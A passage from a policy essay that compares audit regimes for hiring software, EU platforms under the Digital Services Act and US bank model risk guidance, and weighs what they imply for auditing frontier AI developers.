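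The biggest change is that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not complying with the guidance, which sets no enforceable standards, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states. The OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet from its handbook for examiners. KPMG explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank if they link insufficient risk management to unsafe practices or a violation of law. So if a lending model's documentation is too thin to follow, an examiner has to link that to an unsafe practice or a violation, which is harder to do without good documentation.

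There were reasons to loosen the rules. A small bank with three simple models doesn't need the same system as a bank with thousands. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests some people had read it that way. Documentation duties can grow well beyond the written rules when examiners and consultants treat every suggestion as a requirement.

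The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank used Heron to summarise loan applications and an ordinary statistical model to score them, the guidance would cover only the scoring model. The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so they may issue guidance on these systems later. For now, the most experienced model supervisors in the United States have no such guidance for the kind of model that frontier developers make.

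### Criteria, readers, records and consequences

| | Hiring law | Platform audits | Bank guidance since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A clear formula, but no pass mark | Fairly specific for notices and advertising, vague for systemic risks | General principles |
| Who checks the results | A city department that mostly waits for complaints | The Commission and national regulators | Bank examiners |
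| Records | A published summary of the audit | Documents supporting the risk assessments | Model documentation, as good practice |
| After a bad result | Nothing, under this law | A published response, and possibly an investigation and a fine | Criticism if supervisors find a link to unsafe practices or a violation of law |

Three regimes are too few to prove which of these conditions matters most, and they differ in many other ways. The best evidence about criteria comes from the rules on protecting children online. The DSA requires only "appropriate and proportionate measures", so for two rounds platforms and auditors had to decide what that meant. In July 2025 the Commission published detailed guidelines. In the third round, most companies compared their own practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir, and Snapchat added risks that it hadn't listed before, such as the recruitment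 of children into crime. The guidelines aren't binding, but they gave companies and auditors a common text. They may not be the only reason for these changes, because the Commission was also investigating several platforms over the same duty.

Clear criteria can also narrow an audit too much. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who check AI systems or work on standards and training for those checks. Some wanted technical standards to make their work consistent, while others felt that standards often limited it in practice. New York's impact ratio, for example, is easy to calculate and compare, but it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. An auditor could calculate it perfectly without noticing that the software treated disabled applicants unfairly.

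Having a competent official read the audits makes a large difference. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents where the city had found one. Publishing the audits wasn't enough, because someone with the skill to find faults had to read them and the city still had to decide whether to act. Official review is a weak point in Illinois, where state officials have a right only to a redacted audit report.

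Required records help most when their absence counts against the company. FTI treated X's missing documents as a finding, but in New York, investigators had nothing to report about employers who hadn't posted anything. In banking, a supervisor who can no longer criticise poor documentation by itself may have to wait to raise the problem until it has contributed to a loss.

For audits to work, companies also have to expect consequences worse than the burden of complying. Pornhub has put up with two bad audits, and X with one, because changing their services would hurt them more than the embarrassment did. Both the DSA and Local Law 144 also let a company choose and replace its auditor. Groves and colleagues call an auditor under contract to the company "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for one with no such contract. If a regulator appointed the auditor, the company would find it harder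 to replace them after a bad report.

### How far these cases resemble a frontier developer

Audits of frontier AI developers would easily avoid New York's worst problem, which is that the city doesn't know which of its many employers use software the law covers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and regulators can name them. Those companies would still have room to decide which changes are "substantial" or which tests are "relevant". Dangerous abilities are also much harder to reduce to a ratio than hiring decisions.

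Online platforms are a closer match for AI companies. They are few, rich and secretive, their systems change constantly, and the law requires them to assess risks that nobody can define precisely. But outsiders can open a Facebook account and check whether a setting works, so campaigners can catch what an auditor misses. Nobody outside an AI company can discover a discarded pathogen test by opening an account, so an auditor who only checked procedures would do more harm at an AI company than at a platform.

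Banks, like AI developers, have their own modelling teams, internal validators and valuable secrets. But banks eventually find out whether their predictions were right, because borrowers either repay their loans or don't. A developer that estimates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe can't check its estimate this way, since even many uneventful years wouldn't show that it was sound. AI auditors therefore have to rely more on the training and test records, which show how the developer reached its estimate.

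ChatGPT's audits under the EU's Digital Services Act will offer a more direct comparison. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Most services that joined the list in 2024 published their first audits in late 2025, so ChatGPT's first report is probably due in late 2027, shortly before the Illinois requirement begins. OpenAI will have to preserve the documents supporting its risk assessment, but that duty may not cover discarded tests, the same gap as in the federal bill.
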